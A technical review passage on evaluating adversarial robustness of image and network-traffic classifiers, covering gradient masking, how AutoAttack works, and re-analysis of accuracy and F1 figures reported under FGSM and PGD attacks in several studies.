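Thermometer encoding is an example of shattered gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding. That is below the 47% they give for Mądry's network, which doesn't use the encoding. Another defence resized and padded each ImageNet photograph at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their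 strongest attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0% by averaging the gradient over the random transformations.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one in the white-box setting.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the model's gradients, does more damage than a white-box attack.
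- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

John and Behmanush's MobileNet results on MNIST show the first sign, since FGSM did far more damage than PGD. Thermometer encoding showed the second in its designers' own tests, where a transfer attack lowered accuracy to 67% while their white-box attack left it at 80%.

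These signs are good evidence that an attack is missing something, but masking is only one possible reason. PGD can also do worse than FGSM if its steps are too short to reach the edge of the budget, or if the two attacks have different budgets, so those settings are worth checking first. A model can also mask its gradients without showing the obvious signs. Networks with catastrophic overfitting mask their gradients from FGSM, so PGD looks much stronger than FGSM, as one would expect on a healthy network. Some checks are easy to automate. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, compares white-box with black-box results and uses a discrepancy threshold of 0.15.

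Gradient masking was common among published defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. One was Mądry's, and the other kept 15% accuracy at about half the perturbation budget.

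Athalye and colleagues saw no sign of gradient masking in Mądry's method. But when a defence had results on several datasets, they tested it only on the hardest one, so they tested Mądry's method on CIFAR-10, under an L∞ budget. Their finding therefore doesn't conflict with the masking on MNIST under L2.

### How AutoAttack works

Athalye and colleagues had to adapt their attacks to each defence by hand. Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test with no settings to tune, and they presented AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

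Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size, called Auto-PGD or APGD. The first step size is 2ε, and part of each movement carries over into the next. In a 100-step run, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size didn't change at that check. After each halving, APGD goes back to the best point so far. The long early steps explore the whole perturbation budget, and the short later ones refine the result. The second halving rule breaks the cycles in which plain PGD can get stuck.

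The two versions of APGD use different losses. The first keeps cross-entropy. If *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for class *i*, known as a logit, and *p*ᵢ is the resulting probability, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class *y*, *p*_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term of the gradient is close to 0. PGD can still use small gradients because it needs only their sign, but a computer rounds sufficiently small numbers to exactly zero, and PGD doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is zero. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.67. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 never changes the predicted class, but it makes the other two probabilities round to zero. PGD then stops working, so a model can look robust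 merely because its logits are large.

For the second version, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −0.5, and multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. The DLR is positive only when the model makes an error. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which targets nine wrong classes in turn. That variant also needs the fourth-highest logit, so AutoAttack in this form can't test a two-class model.

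The third attack, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), searches for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than raising a loss within a fixed budget. It succeeds if that change is no larger than ε. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, based on the model's output scores rather than gradients. It can query the model up to 5,000 times.

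The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR under the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often the strongest. Under APGD, which sets its step size automatically, it was 54.00% and 48.53%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR therefore lowered average accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while switching to automatic steps lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9.

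### How far reported accuracies fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers and measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The table shows six of them, including defences by Wang and Zhang, by Pang and colleagues, and by Taghanaki and colleagues. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

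| Model | First reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wong, CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 45.90% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Taghanaki, MNIST | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

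For Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, PGD came close to the AutoAttack result. The three-point drop means that about one in 16 of the images that had seemed robust under PGD were not. For Wang and Zhang's network, more than half of such images were not robust. This network had appeared about 20 points more robust than Mądry's under PGD, but it was 17 points less robust under AutoAttack. Errors that differ this much between networks can reverse their ranking, which is a more serious problem than a uniform overestimate.

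APGD with cross-entropy loss failed badly on Pang's network, leaving accuracy at 89.48%, while Square Attack lowered it to 35.82% without gradients and the targeted DLR version of APGD lowered it to 0%. On MNIST, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four attacks. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry's network by two percentage points more than APGD with either loss, so gradients may have been slightly misleading there even under the L∞ budget.

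Some of these drops have causes other than PGD, since some of the original papers used weaker attacks, such as FGSM, and some tested only part of the test set. In the single case where AutoAttack found no lower accuracy, the original paper had used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, and measured 52.81%, against 52.84% under AutoAttack. PGD can thus match AutoAttack on some models when used thoroughly, though 36,000 steps per image is a lot of computation.

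One MNIST model has been mathematically proven to keep at least 93.32% accuracy under any change within the budget. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, which is at most 0.64 points above the true worst case. The figure first reported for this model, 96.38%, was at least 2.4 points too high.

### Leading robust accuracies

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 of these models. The leader on CIFAR-10, a very wide residual network, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, which is 31 points above the robust accuracy of Mądry's network on the same test. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, so robustness still comes with lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the leading model has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255.

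*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for both PGD and AutoAttack on four robust ImageNet models, using the same 1,000 photographs and ε = 4/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 |
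| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 |

The four models rank in the same order under both attacks, and the gap between the attacks is smallest for the two most robust models. All four were trained on PGD examples, so these results provide little evidence about other kinds of defence.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure for CIFAR-10, 76.63%, from a randomised model that had no adversarial training. The paper tested this model with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages 20 gradients at every step, so the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's 75.28%. Randomised models are also harder to test. When Croce and Hein re-tested nine such results in 2020, accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven of them.

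AutoAttack doesn't always find the worst case either. RobustBench therefore lists the best known accuracy, the lowest that any attack has produced, beside the AutoAttack result (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). The two figures often match, as they do for the CIFAR-100 models ranked 21st to 25th.

### What PGD is still used for

PGD remains the usual way to make adversarial training examples. The four ImageNet models of Reznik and colleagues were trained with only three PGD steps. Researchers also use PGD for frequent checks during training, as Pan does, and for step-by-step diagnosis, as Durgule does. Many papers still report it alongside other attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, gives results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

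One reason to keep PGD is that it takes less computation than AutoAttack. Ten-step PGD takes ten gradient computations per image, whereas an image that survives all of AutoAttack goes through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further queries. The additional attacks in AutoAttack may also contribute nothing on models with informative gradients. Pan found that FAB and Square Attack broke no images that the two versions of APGD had not already broken.

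Testers can also easily adapt PGD by changing its loss, averaging its gradients or replacing an operation that blocks them. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the seven defences with such changes. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, so a defence may withstand them all and still fail against an attack designed for it. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test.

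Relying on PGD alone is risky because its error is unknown in advance. The error was 1.6 points for Swin-L and about 40 for Wang and Zhang's network, and a reader could not have told from either PGD score whether the error was large or small. Adding steps does not reliably fix this, because Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations at a fixed step size. Athalye and colleagues recommend the safer approach of designing attacks with full knowledge of the defence, running several of them, and scoring each image by the most damaging result.

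## F1 and per-class error counts in two image classification studies

The image experiments so far mostly report accuracy. FGSM and PGD can cause far more errors in one class than in another, and a single F1 score can hide this. For one detector of AI-generated images, F1 even rose as the attack's budget grew.

### A detector of AI-generated images

In *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to tell AI-generated images from natural photographs. The AI images came from Stable Diffusion and the photographs from ImageNet. The test set contained 8,000 of each. "Natural" was the positive class, so the published precision, recall and F1 are for that class only.

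Both attacks were white-box and used ε = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. PGD took ten steps of ε/3, so a pixel could move by up to 3.3ε, more than enough to cross the whole budget. Yumlembam and colleagues normalised the pixels before the attack, which included dividing them by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If ε applies to the normalised values, as their description implies, the three budgets are about 0.002, 0.007 and 0.011 on the 0–1 scale. The smallest is about 0.6 of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

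| Attack | ε | Accuracy | F1, natural | AI labelled AI | AI labelled natural | Natural labelled AI | Natural labelled natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 0.998 | 7,981 | 19 | 14 | 7,986 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 44.7% | 0.600 | 531 | 7,469 | 1,378 | 6,622 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 48.2% | 0.634 | 523 | 7,477 | 811 | 7,189 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 50.9% | 0.660 | 520 | 7,480 | 380 | 7,620 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 35.5% | 0.521 | 63 | 7,937 | 2,391 | 5,609 |
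| PGD | 0.03 | 40.3% | 0.574 | 7 | 7,993 | 1,562 | 6,438 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 40.6% | 0.577 | 0 | 8,000 | 1,508 | 6,492 |

PGD lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points more than FGSM at every budget, and F1 by 0.06 to 0.08 more. At ε = 0.01, PGD caused 1,481 more errors than FGSM, about two thirds of them on natural photographs (1,013, compared with 468 on AI images). Someone trying to pass off AI images as photographs would have gained little from PGD's extra steps, because FGSM already got 93% of the AI images classified as photographs.

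### Why F1 rose with the budget

F1 under FGSM rose from 0.600 to 0.660 when ε increased from 0.01 to 0.05. At the larger ε, the detector made 11 more errors on AI images but 998 fewer on natural ones. It labelled 94% of all images natural, up from 88% at the smaller ε, so recall for the natural class rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while precision stayed close to 0.5.

A classifier can score well on F1 without looking at its input. If it calls everything positive, its recall is 1 and its precision is π, the share of positives in the test set. Its F1 is then

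$$F1_{\text{constant}} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With balanced classes, π = 1/2, and a classifier that always predicts the positive class has an F1 of 2/3, or 0.667. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that this constant prediction maximises expected F1 for a classifier with no information about its inputs.

van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, recommend the constant-answer score as a minimum that any new two-class model should beat. Some ordinary models don't. On a heart disease dataset in which 46% of patients were positive, the constant answer earns 0.629, and both a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier scored lower.

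All six F1 scores under attack are below 0.667, the score the detector would have got by calling every image natural. At an F1 of 0.660, about a third below the original score, the detector had lost nearly all its ability to recognise AI images. The increase from 0.600 to 0.660 brought F1 closer to the score for giving every image that same label.

In a test without any attack, the same detector labelled every image natural. Yumlembam and colleagues showed it 1,178 real faces and 1,420 faces from StyleGAN3, a generator absent from its training data. Its accuracy was 45.3% and its F1 was 0.624, the value the formula gives for a constant answer on that mix of classes.

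F1 looks very different with AI images as the positive class:

| ε | Natural, FGSM | Natural, PGD | AI, FGSM | AI, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.107 | 0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.634 | 0.574 | 0.112 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.660 | 0.577 | 0.117 | 0.000 |

For a tool meant to flag AI images, the AI class is the more natural positive class, and both attacks left the detector with almost no ability to identify it. Macro F1 was 0.353 under FGSM and 0.266 under PGD at ε = 0.01, compared with 0.333 for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

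Even without an attack, F1 can depend heavily on which class is treated as positive. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a confusion matrix whose F1 is 0.727 with one class as positive and 0.984 with the other. The Matthews correlation coefficient avoids this problem because it uses all four counts and doesn't change when the classes swap roles. It ranges from −1 to 1, with an expected value of 0 for random guessing. Calculated from the detector's counts at ε = 0.01, it is −0.16 under FGSM and −0.40 under PGD.

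### Recovering class errors from accuracy and F1

Many papers report accuracy and F1 without a confusion matrix. For a two-class problem, a reader who knows the class sizes can usually reconstruct the matrix from those two scores. Fazekas and Kovács (2023) point out in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* that only two of the matrix's four counts can vary independently, because the right and wrong answers for each class must add up to the size of that class.

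Let *A* be the accuracy, *F* the F1 score and *M* the number of test inputs. The total number of errors, FP + FN, is (1 − *A*)*M*. Rearranging the definition of F1 gives

$$\frac{F}{1-F} = \frac{2\,TP}{FP+FN} \qquad\text{so}\qquad TP = \frac{F\,(1-A)\,M}{2\,(1-F)}$$

If half the inputs are positive, dividing TP by *M*/2 gives the share of positives that the model gets right, *r*. Accuracy is then the plain average of *r* and the share of negatives it gets right, *s*:

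$$r = \frac{F\,(1-A)}{1-F} \qquad s = 2A - r$$

For FGSM at ε = 0.01, the published accuracy of 0.4471 and F1 of 0.5995 give *r* = 0.828 and *s* = 0.067, so the classifier got about 83% of natural images right and 93% of AI images wrong. For PGD, the accuracy of 0.3545 and F1 of 0.5207 give *r* = 0.701 and *s* = 0.008, so it got about 70% of natural images right and 99% of AI images wrong.

In the published counts, the detector correctly classified 6,622 of 8,000 natural images (82.8%) under FGSM and 5,609 (70.1%) under PGD. It correctly classified 531 of 8,000 AI images (6.6%) under FGSM and 63 (0.8%) under PGD.

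The F1 of the AI class follows from the same quantities:

$$F1_{\text{AI}} = \frac{s}{1+s-A}$$

This gives 0.11 under FGSM and 0.01 under PGD, again matching the counts.

Rounding matters when a share is close to zero. For PGD at ε = 0.05, the published accuracy of 0.4057 and F1 of 0.5773 give *s* = −0.0003, but a share can't be negative. The true value is 0 because the detector missed every AI image.

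Once two scores have been used to reconstruct the matrix, any further score can be used to check them. The reconstructed matrix for FGSM at ε = 0.01 gives a precision of 0.470, which matches the published value. Fazekas and Kovács released software that automates such checks by searching for whole-number counts that reproduce every reported score within its rounding. If no such counts exist, either a score or the assumed set-up is wrong.

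### Natural images that PGD missed

The confusion matrices also show that PGD was weaker than it should have been. Accuracy under PGD rose from 35.5% at ε = 0.01 to 40.6% at ε = 0.05. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats such a rise as a likely sign of a flawed attack.

PGD fooled the detector on 2,391 natural images at ε = 0.01 but only 1,508 at ε = 0.05, so at the larger budget it must have missed changes that would have fooled the detector on at least 883 images. Counting those images as errors lowers the accuracy at ε = 0.05 from 40.6% to at most 35.1%. FGSM has the same problem, though this is less surprising for a one-step attack.

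Yumlembam and colleagues suggest that the attacks push images towards the features the detector associates with natural photographs. This fits the results for AI images, but an attack on a natural photograph pushes it the other way, so the explanation doesn't account for the photographs the detector still classified correctly.

Large logits may have protected some of the natural images from PGD by making the gradient round to zero. The detector produces a single logit *z* and converts it into a probability σ(*z*) that the image is natural. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to *z* is σ(*z*) − 1 for a natural image and σ(*z*) for an AI image. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(*z*) rounds to exactly 1 once *z* is above about 17. The gradient for a natural image is then zero, whereas an AI image with *z* = −17 still has a tiny but usable gradient. Checking the detector's logits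 would show whether this happened.

Such attacks can make detectors misclassify natural images. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) describes PGD attacks on both real and fake images against five other detectors at ε = 8/255. Three detectors failed entirely, and the other two misclassified nearly all images. The difference in results may come partly from the budget, which is almost three times the largest one in the Stable Diffusion experiment if the latter applies to normalised pixels. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for such detectors, used still larger budgets of 16/255 and 32/255. It also found that detectors generally lacked robustness to white-box PGD, despite doing well on unaltered images.

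### When the detector may decline to answer

Yumlembam and colleagues mainly aimed to let the detector reject uncertain predictions. One of their uncertainty measures came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an input differs more from its training data.

At ε = 0.01, this measure rejected 99.7% of the wrong predictions under PGD but only 50.8% of those under FGSM. About 28 of PGD's 10,328 errors would have passed the filter, compared with about 4,350 of FGSM's 8,847. With the filter in place, FGSM was much more damaging than PGD, although it had lowered accuracy less. The filter rejected 30% of the correct predictions under PGD and 5% under FGSM.

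A weighted combination of six uncertainty measures gave a less extreme result. It rejected 74.7% of the errors under PGD and 42.9% under FGSM, so it would have let through about 2,600 errors under PGD and about 5,050 under FGSM.

These attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the filter could add the uncertainty measure to the loss and search for images that fool both the classifier and the filter. The filter's near-perfect rejection of PGD errors is therefore weak evidence that it would stop such an attacker.

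### An earlier study of chest X-rays

Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq had already reported all four scores for both attacks on a medical task in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (2024). Three models sorted children's chest X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Two were the standard image networks VGG16 and VGG19, and the third, the Stack Model, combined MobileNetV2 and DenseNet169.

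The attacked test set had 100 images per class at each of five budgets: 0.001, 0.006, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4. Ashraf and colleagues don't give the number or size of the PGD steps. The table shows the range of each score over the five budgets. Precision, recall and F1 are averages weighted by class size.

| Model | Attack | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | 86% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
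| VGG16 | FGSM | 31–35% | 0.31–0.36 | 0.31–0.35 | 0.31–0.35 |
| VGG16 | PGD | 30–37% | 0.30–0.39 | 0.30–0.37 | 0.28–0.35 |
| VGG19 | None | 84% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| VGG19 | FGSM | 34–38% | 0.34–0.39 | 0.34–0.38 | 0.33–0.38 |
| VGG19 | PGD | 31–38% | 0.27–0.38 | 0.31–0.38 | 0.26–0.33 |
| Stack Model | None | 82.6% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Stack Model | FGSM | 28–37% | 0.28–0.37 | 0.28–0.37 | 0.27–0.36 |
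| Stack Model | PGD | 30–36% | 0.30–0.36 | 0.30–0.36 | 0.29–0.35 |

The clean results contradict each other. Recall weighted by class size always equals accuracy, yet VGG16 has an accuracy of 86% and a recall of 0.33. The other two models have similar mismatches. Under attack, recall equals accuracy in all 30 combinations of model, attack and budget. The attacks ​greatly reduced the reported accuracy but barely changed the reported F1, and FGSM at ε = 0.001 raised the F1 of VGG19 from 0.37 to 0.38.

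Scores under attack also barely change with the perturbation budget ε. VGG16's accuracy under FGSM was 31% at both ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.4. On the 0–1 pixel scale, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, while 0.4 can turn a mid-grey pixel almost black or white.

A very small change to an image can cause many errors, as it did with the AI-image detector, and accuracy can then level off as ε increases. Ashraf and colleagues cite an earlier study of a pneumonia model whose performance fell sharply under PGD between ε = 0.0001 and 0.009 and then stayed fairly stable, with a lowest accuracy of 33.33%.

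It is harder to explain why the curve is flat at the level of random guessing. A successful white-box attack makes a model choose wrong answers, so it should push accuracy well below chance, as PGD did with the AI-image detector. The 30 attacked accuracies average 33.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Random guessing among three equal classes on 300 images gives an average of 33.3% and the same standard deviation.

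A model that gave every image the same label wouldn't produce these results either. With three equally sized classes, its accuracy would also be 33.3%, but its F1 would be 0.50 for one class and 0 for the other two, averaging 0.17. The reported F1 scores lie between 0.26 and 0.38, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing evenly at random among the classes.

Mistakenly comparing the predictions with a list of true labels in a different order would produce such numbers. The clean test set had 234 normal, 242 bacterial and 140 viral images. If a model predicted the classes in roughly those proportions and someone then shuffled the labels, recall would be about 0.35. The three clean recalls are 0.33, 0.35 and 0.38. The clean accuracies could still be right if they were calculated separately.

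The study's defence results fit this explanation less well. To remove the perturbations, Ashraf and colleagues passed the attacked images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image. Accuracy was then between 31% and 49%, and at least 41% in 24 of the 30 cases. Shuffled labels would rarely produce such high values on classes of equal size, so the mistake would have had to affect only some of the calculations. Baygin and colleagues caution that inconsistent scores alone don't show that the experiment was faulty.

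These results are no basis for ranking the two attacks. Averaged over models and budgets, accuracy was 34.1% under FGSM and 33.0% under PGD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PGD reduced VGG16's accuracy from 86% to 33% in the case that Ashraf and colleagues call the most successful attack. That is a drop of 53 points, not the 67% they report, which is the error rate after the attack. VGG16's accuracy fell further in other cases, by up to 55 points under FGSM and 56 under PGD.

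## Network intrusion detectors and rare classes

A network intrusion detector classifies network traffic records as benign or as attacks, and often identifies the type of attack. The data for the AI-image detector in the previous section had as many AI images as photographs, but on most networks attacks are a small minority. An intrusion detector can therefore miss nearly every attack and still have high accuracy.

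### A constructed example with 100 malicious connections

Suppose 100 of 1,000 connections are malicious and the detector raises 18 false alarms. An intruder has no reason to disguise benign traffic, so FGSM and PGD alter only the malicious connections in this example, and the number of false alarms stays at 18.

| Attack | Malicious caught | Accuracy | Precision | F1, malicious | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
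|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.972 |
| FGSM | 50 | 93.2% | 73.5% | 0.595 | 0.779 | 0.926 |
| PGD | 10 | 89.2% | 35.7% | 0.156 | 0.549 | 0.864 |

PGD lowers accuracy by 8 points and the malicious class's F1 by 71. The two attacks differ by 4 points in accuracy and 44 in F1. Accuracy changes so little because, when the number of false alarms is fixed, it falls by the malicious share of the traffic times the fall in recall. Here, 10% of the traffic is malicious and recall falls by 80 points, so accuracy falls by 8. If only 1% of the traffic were malicious, the same fall in recall would lower accuracy by 0.8 points.

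A detector that never raised an alarm would have 90% accuracy on these connections, slightly more than this detector has under PGD. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) describes a similar problem with real data. In one of its test scenarios, 77% of the records were benign and the attacks altered only malicious ones, so accuracy could stay as high as 77% even if every altered record evaded detection.

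F1 also depends on how common malicious traffic is. Suppose the same detector, which catches 90% of malicious connections and raises alarms on 2% of benign ones, is tested on 500 of each. Under PGD, its F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.18 and its accuracy from 94% to 54%. If only 1% of the traffic is malicious, its F1 is 0.46 even without PGD. An F1 score from a balanced test set can therefore be much higher than the same detector's score on a real network.

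### Macro, weighted and per-class F1

In the constructed example, PGD lowers weighted F1 by 11 points, macro F1 by 38 and the malicious class's F1 by 71, all computed from the same predictions. Weighted F1 behaves much like accuracy because the benign class has nine tenths of the weight. *GTCN-G* (2025) uses weighted F1 because accuracy is unreliable on imbalanced traffic, but weighted F1 has nearly the same weakness.

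Accuracy and F1 can differ just as much on real data. *IGRF-RFE* (2022) tested a neural network on unaltered records from UNSW-NB15, a standard intrusion dataset. Accuracy was 84.24% and weighted F1 was 0.829, but the unweighted average F1 over the six classes listed was 0.659. For denial-of-service attacks, which try to overload a system, F1 was 0.111 because the network caught only about one in 15. *A Hybrid Intrusion Detection System for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (2026) reports 96.60% accuracy and a macro F1 of 85.31%, and attributes the difference to class imbalance.

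Macro F1 has its own drawback in that a handful of records can change it. The detector in *ST-GAT* (2026) had a perfect F1 on two kinds of denial-of-service attack, but the test set contained only nine records of one and three of the other. At 95% confidence, a detector that catches three out of three could still miss up to 63% of such attacks. Missing one of the three would have lowered that class's F1 to 0.8.

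An even smaller class appears in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). They trained three detectors on traffic from internet-connected devices, divided into 12 classes, and tested them on 246,283 records. Only one record was an ARP spoofing attack, in which an intruder impersonates another device on a local network. The table shows F1 on unaltered records. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the published class scores.

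| Detector | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | UDP flood (142 records) | ARP spoofing (1 record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.343 | 0.041 |
| LSTM | 0.994 | 0.879 | 0.518 | 0.095 |
| Random forest | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.967 | 0.000 |

Raj and colleagues write that all three models struggled with ARP spoofing, but only the random forest missed the class's single record. The CNN and the LSTM must have caught it, because their F1 scores are above zero. The CNN's F1 of 0.041 means that it also raised 47 false alarms for this class, and the LSTM's 0.095 means that it raised 19. Missing the record lowered the random forest's macro F1 by up to 0.083, or a twelfth.

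UDP floods, which swamp a target with packets, made up 0.06% of the test set. If the CNN had stopped recognising them altogether, that class's lower score would have reduced weighted F1 by only 0.0002, but macro F1 by 0.029.

### Both attacks at the same budget on 12 traffic classes

Raj and colleagues gave FGSM and PGD the same budgets, ε, measured in standard deviations of each feature. PGD started from the original record and took 40 steps of ε/4, which add up to ten times the budget. The model they call a CNN has six fully connected layers and no convolutions. The LSTM, a network designed for sequences, received each record as a single step. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, has no gradient, so they attacked it with examples computed on the CNN.

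| Detector | ε | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Weighted F1, FGSM | Weighted F1, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.4% | 0.960 | 0.887 |
| CNN | 0.05 | 56.1% | 45.3% | 0.593 | 0.475 |
| CNN | 0.1 | 49.5% | 28.7% | 0.487 | 0.286 |
| LSTM | 0.01 | 85.0% | 68.6% | 0.872 | 0.731 |
| LSTM | 0.05 | 58.3% | 49.0% | 0.569 | 0.483 |
| LSTM | 0.1 | 51.3% | 29.6% | 0.481 | 0.250 |
| Random forest | 0.01 | 26.8% | 26.9% | 0.116 | 0.118 |
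| Random forest | 0.05 | 26.6% | 26.6% | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Random forest | 0.1 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 0.112 | 0.139 |

On the two neural networks, accuracy was 9 to 22 points lower under PGD than under FGSM, and weighted F1 was 7 to 23 points lower. Both gaps were largest at ε = 0.1.

The random forest had the best clean accuracy, 99.98%, and lost about 73 points at the smallest budget under either attack. Its scores after the attack are close to those of a detector that labels everything benign, which on this test set would have 26.9% accuracy and, by the constant-answer formula for F1, a weighted F1 of 0.114. The forest was probably missing nearly all malicious traffic, so PGD could hardly lower its scores further than FGSM had.

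Raj and colleagues give per-class results under attack only in charts and a few remarks. They report that ARP spoofing and UDP floods became undetectable in many of the tests. Among the broader categories, benign traffic was affected most on the two neural networks, where its F1 fell to around 0.2 under FGSM at ε = 0.1, while password-guessing attacks stayed relatively easy to detect.

The score for benign traffic is low partly because the attacks altered benign records as well as malicious ones. The fall in accuracy therefore includes both false alarms on altered benign traffic and missed intrusions. An intruder trying to go unnoticed would want only the missed intrusions, so a separate count of malicious records labelled benign would be more useful than accuracy or weighted F1.

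### A larger budget for PGD

Awad, Zakaria and Hassan (2025), in *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness*, combined several defences for an intrusion detector, after first measuring how adversarial attacks affected it without them. They used CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of benign traffic and 14 kinds of attack. Their detector, a network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, had an F1 of 0.98 on unaltered records. They computed the adversarial examples on a smaller substitute network with about the same F1, so these were transfer attacks.

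| Attack | ε | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| FGSM | 0.2 | 54.5% | 66% | 54% | 59% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.3 | 46% | 57% | 46% | 54% |

Recall matches accuracy in every row, apart from rounding, so the scores are probably averages weighted by class size. If so, the published F1 under PGD is too high. The harmonic mean is a concave function, so a weighted F1 can't exceed the harmonic mean of the weighted precision and recall, which is 51% here. The basic iterative method's published F1 of 52% is also too high, since the maximum for its precision and recall is 49%. If the published precision and recall are right, F1 was at least 8 points lower under PGD than under FGSM, instead of the 5 points calculated from the published F1 scores.

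PGD's budget was also 50% larger than FGSM's, and Awad and colleagues did not run FGSM at PGD's ε of 0.3. When Raj and colleagues doubled FGSM's budget from 0.05 to 0.1, accuracy fell by about 7 more points on each neural network. The two studies scale their features differently, but this suggests that the larger budget could account for much of the 8.5-point gap in accuracy. Transfer may have narrowed the gap, because many steps can fit an example too closely to the substitute network. The experiment can't separate these effects from the benefit of taking more steps.

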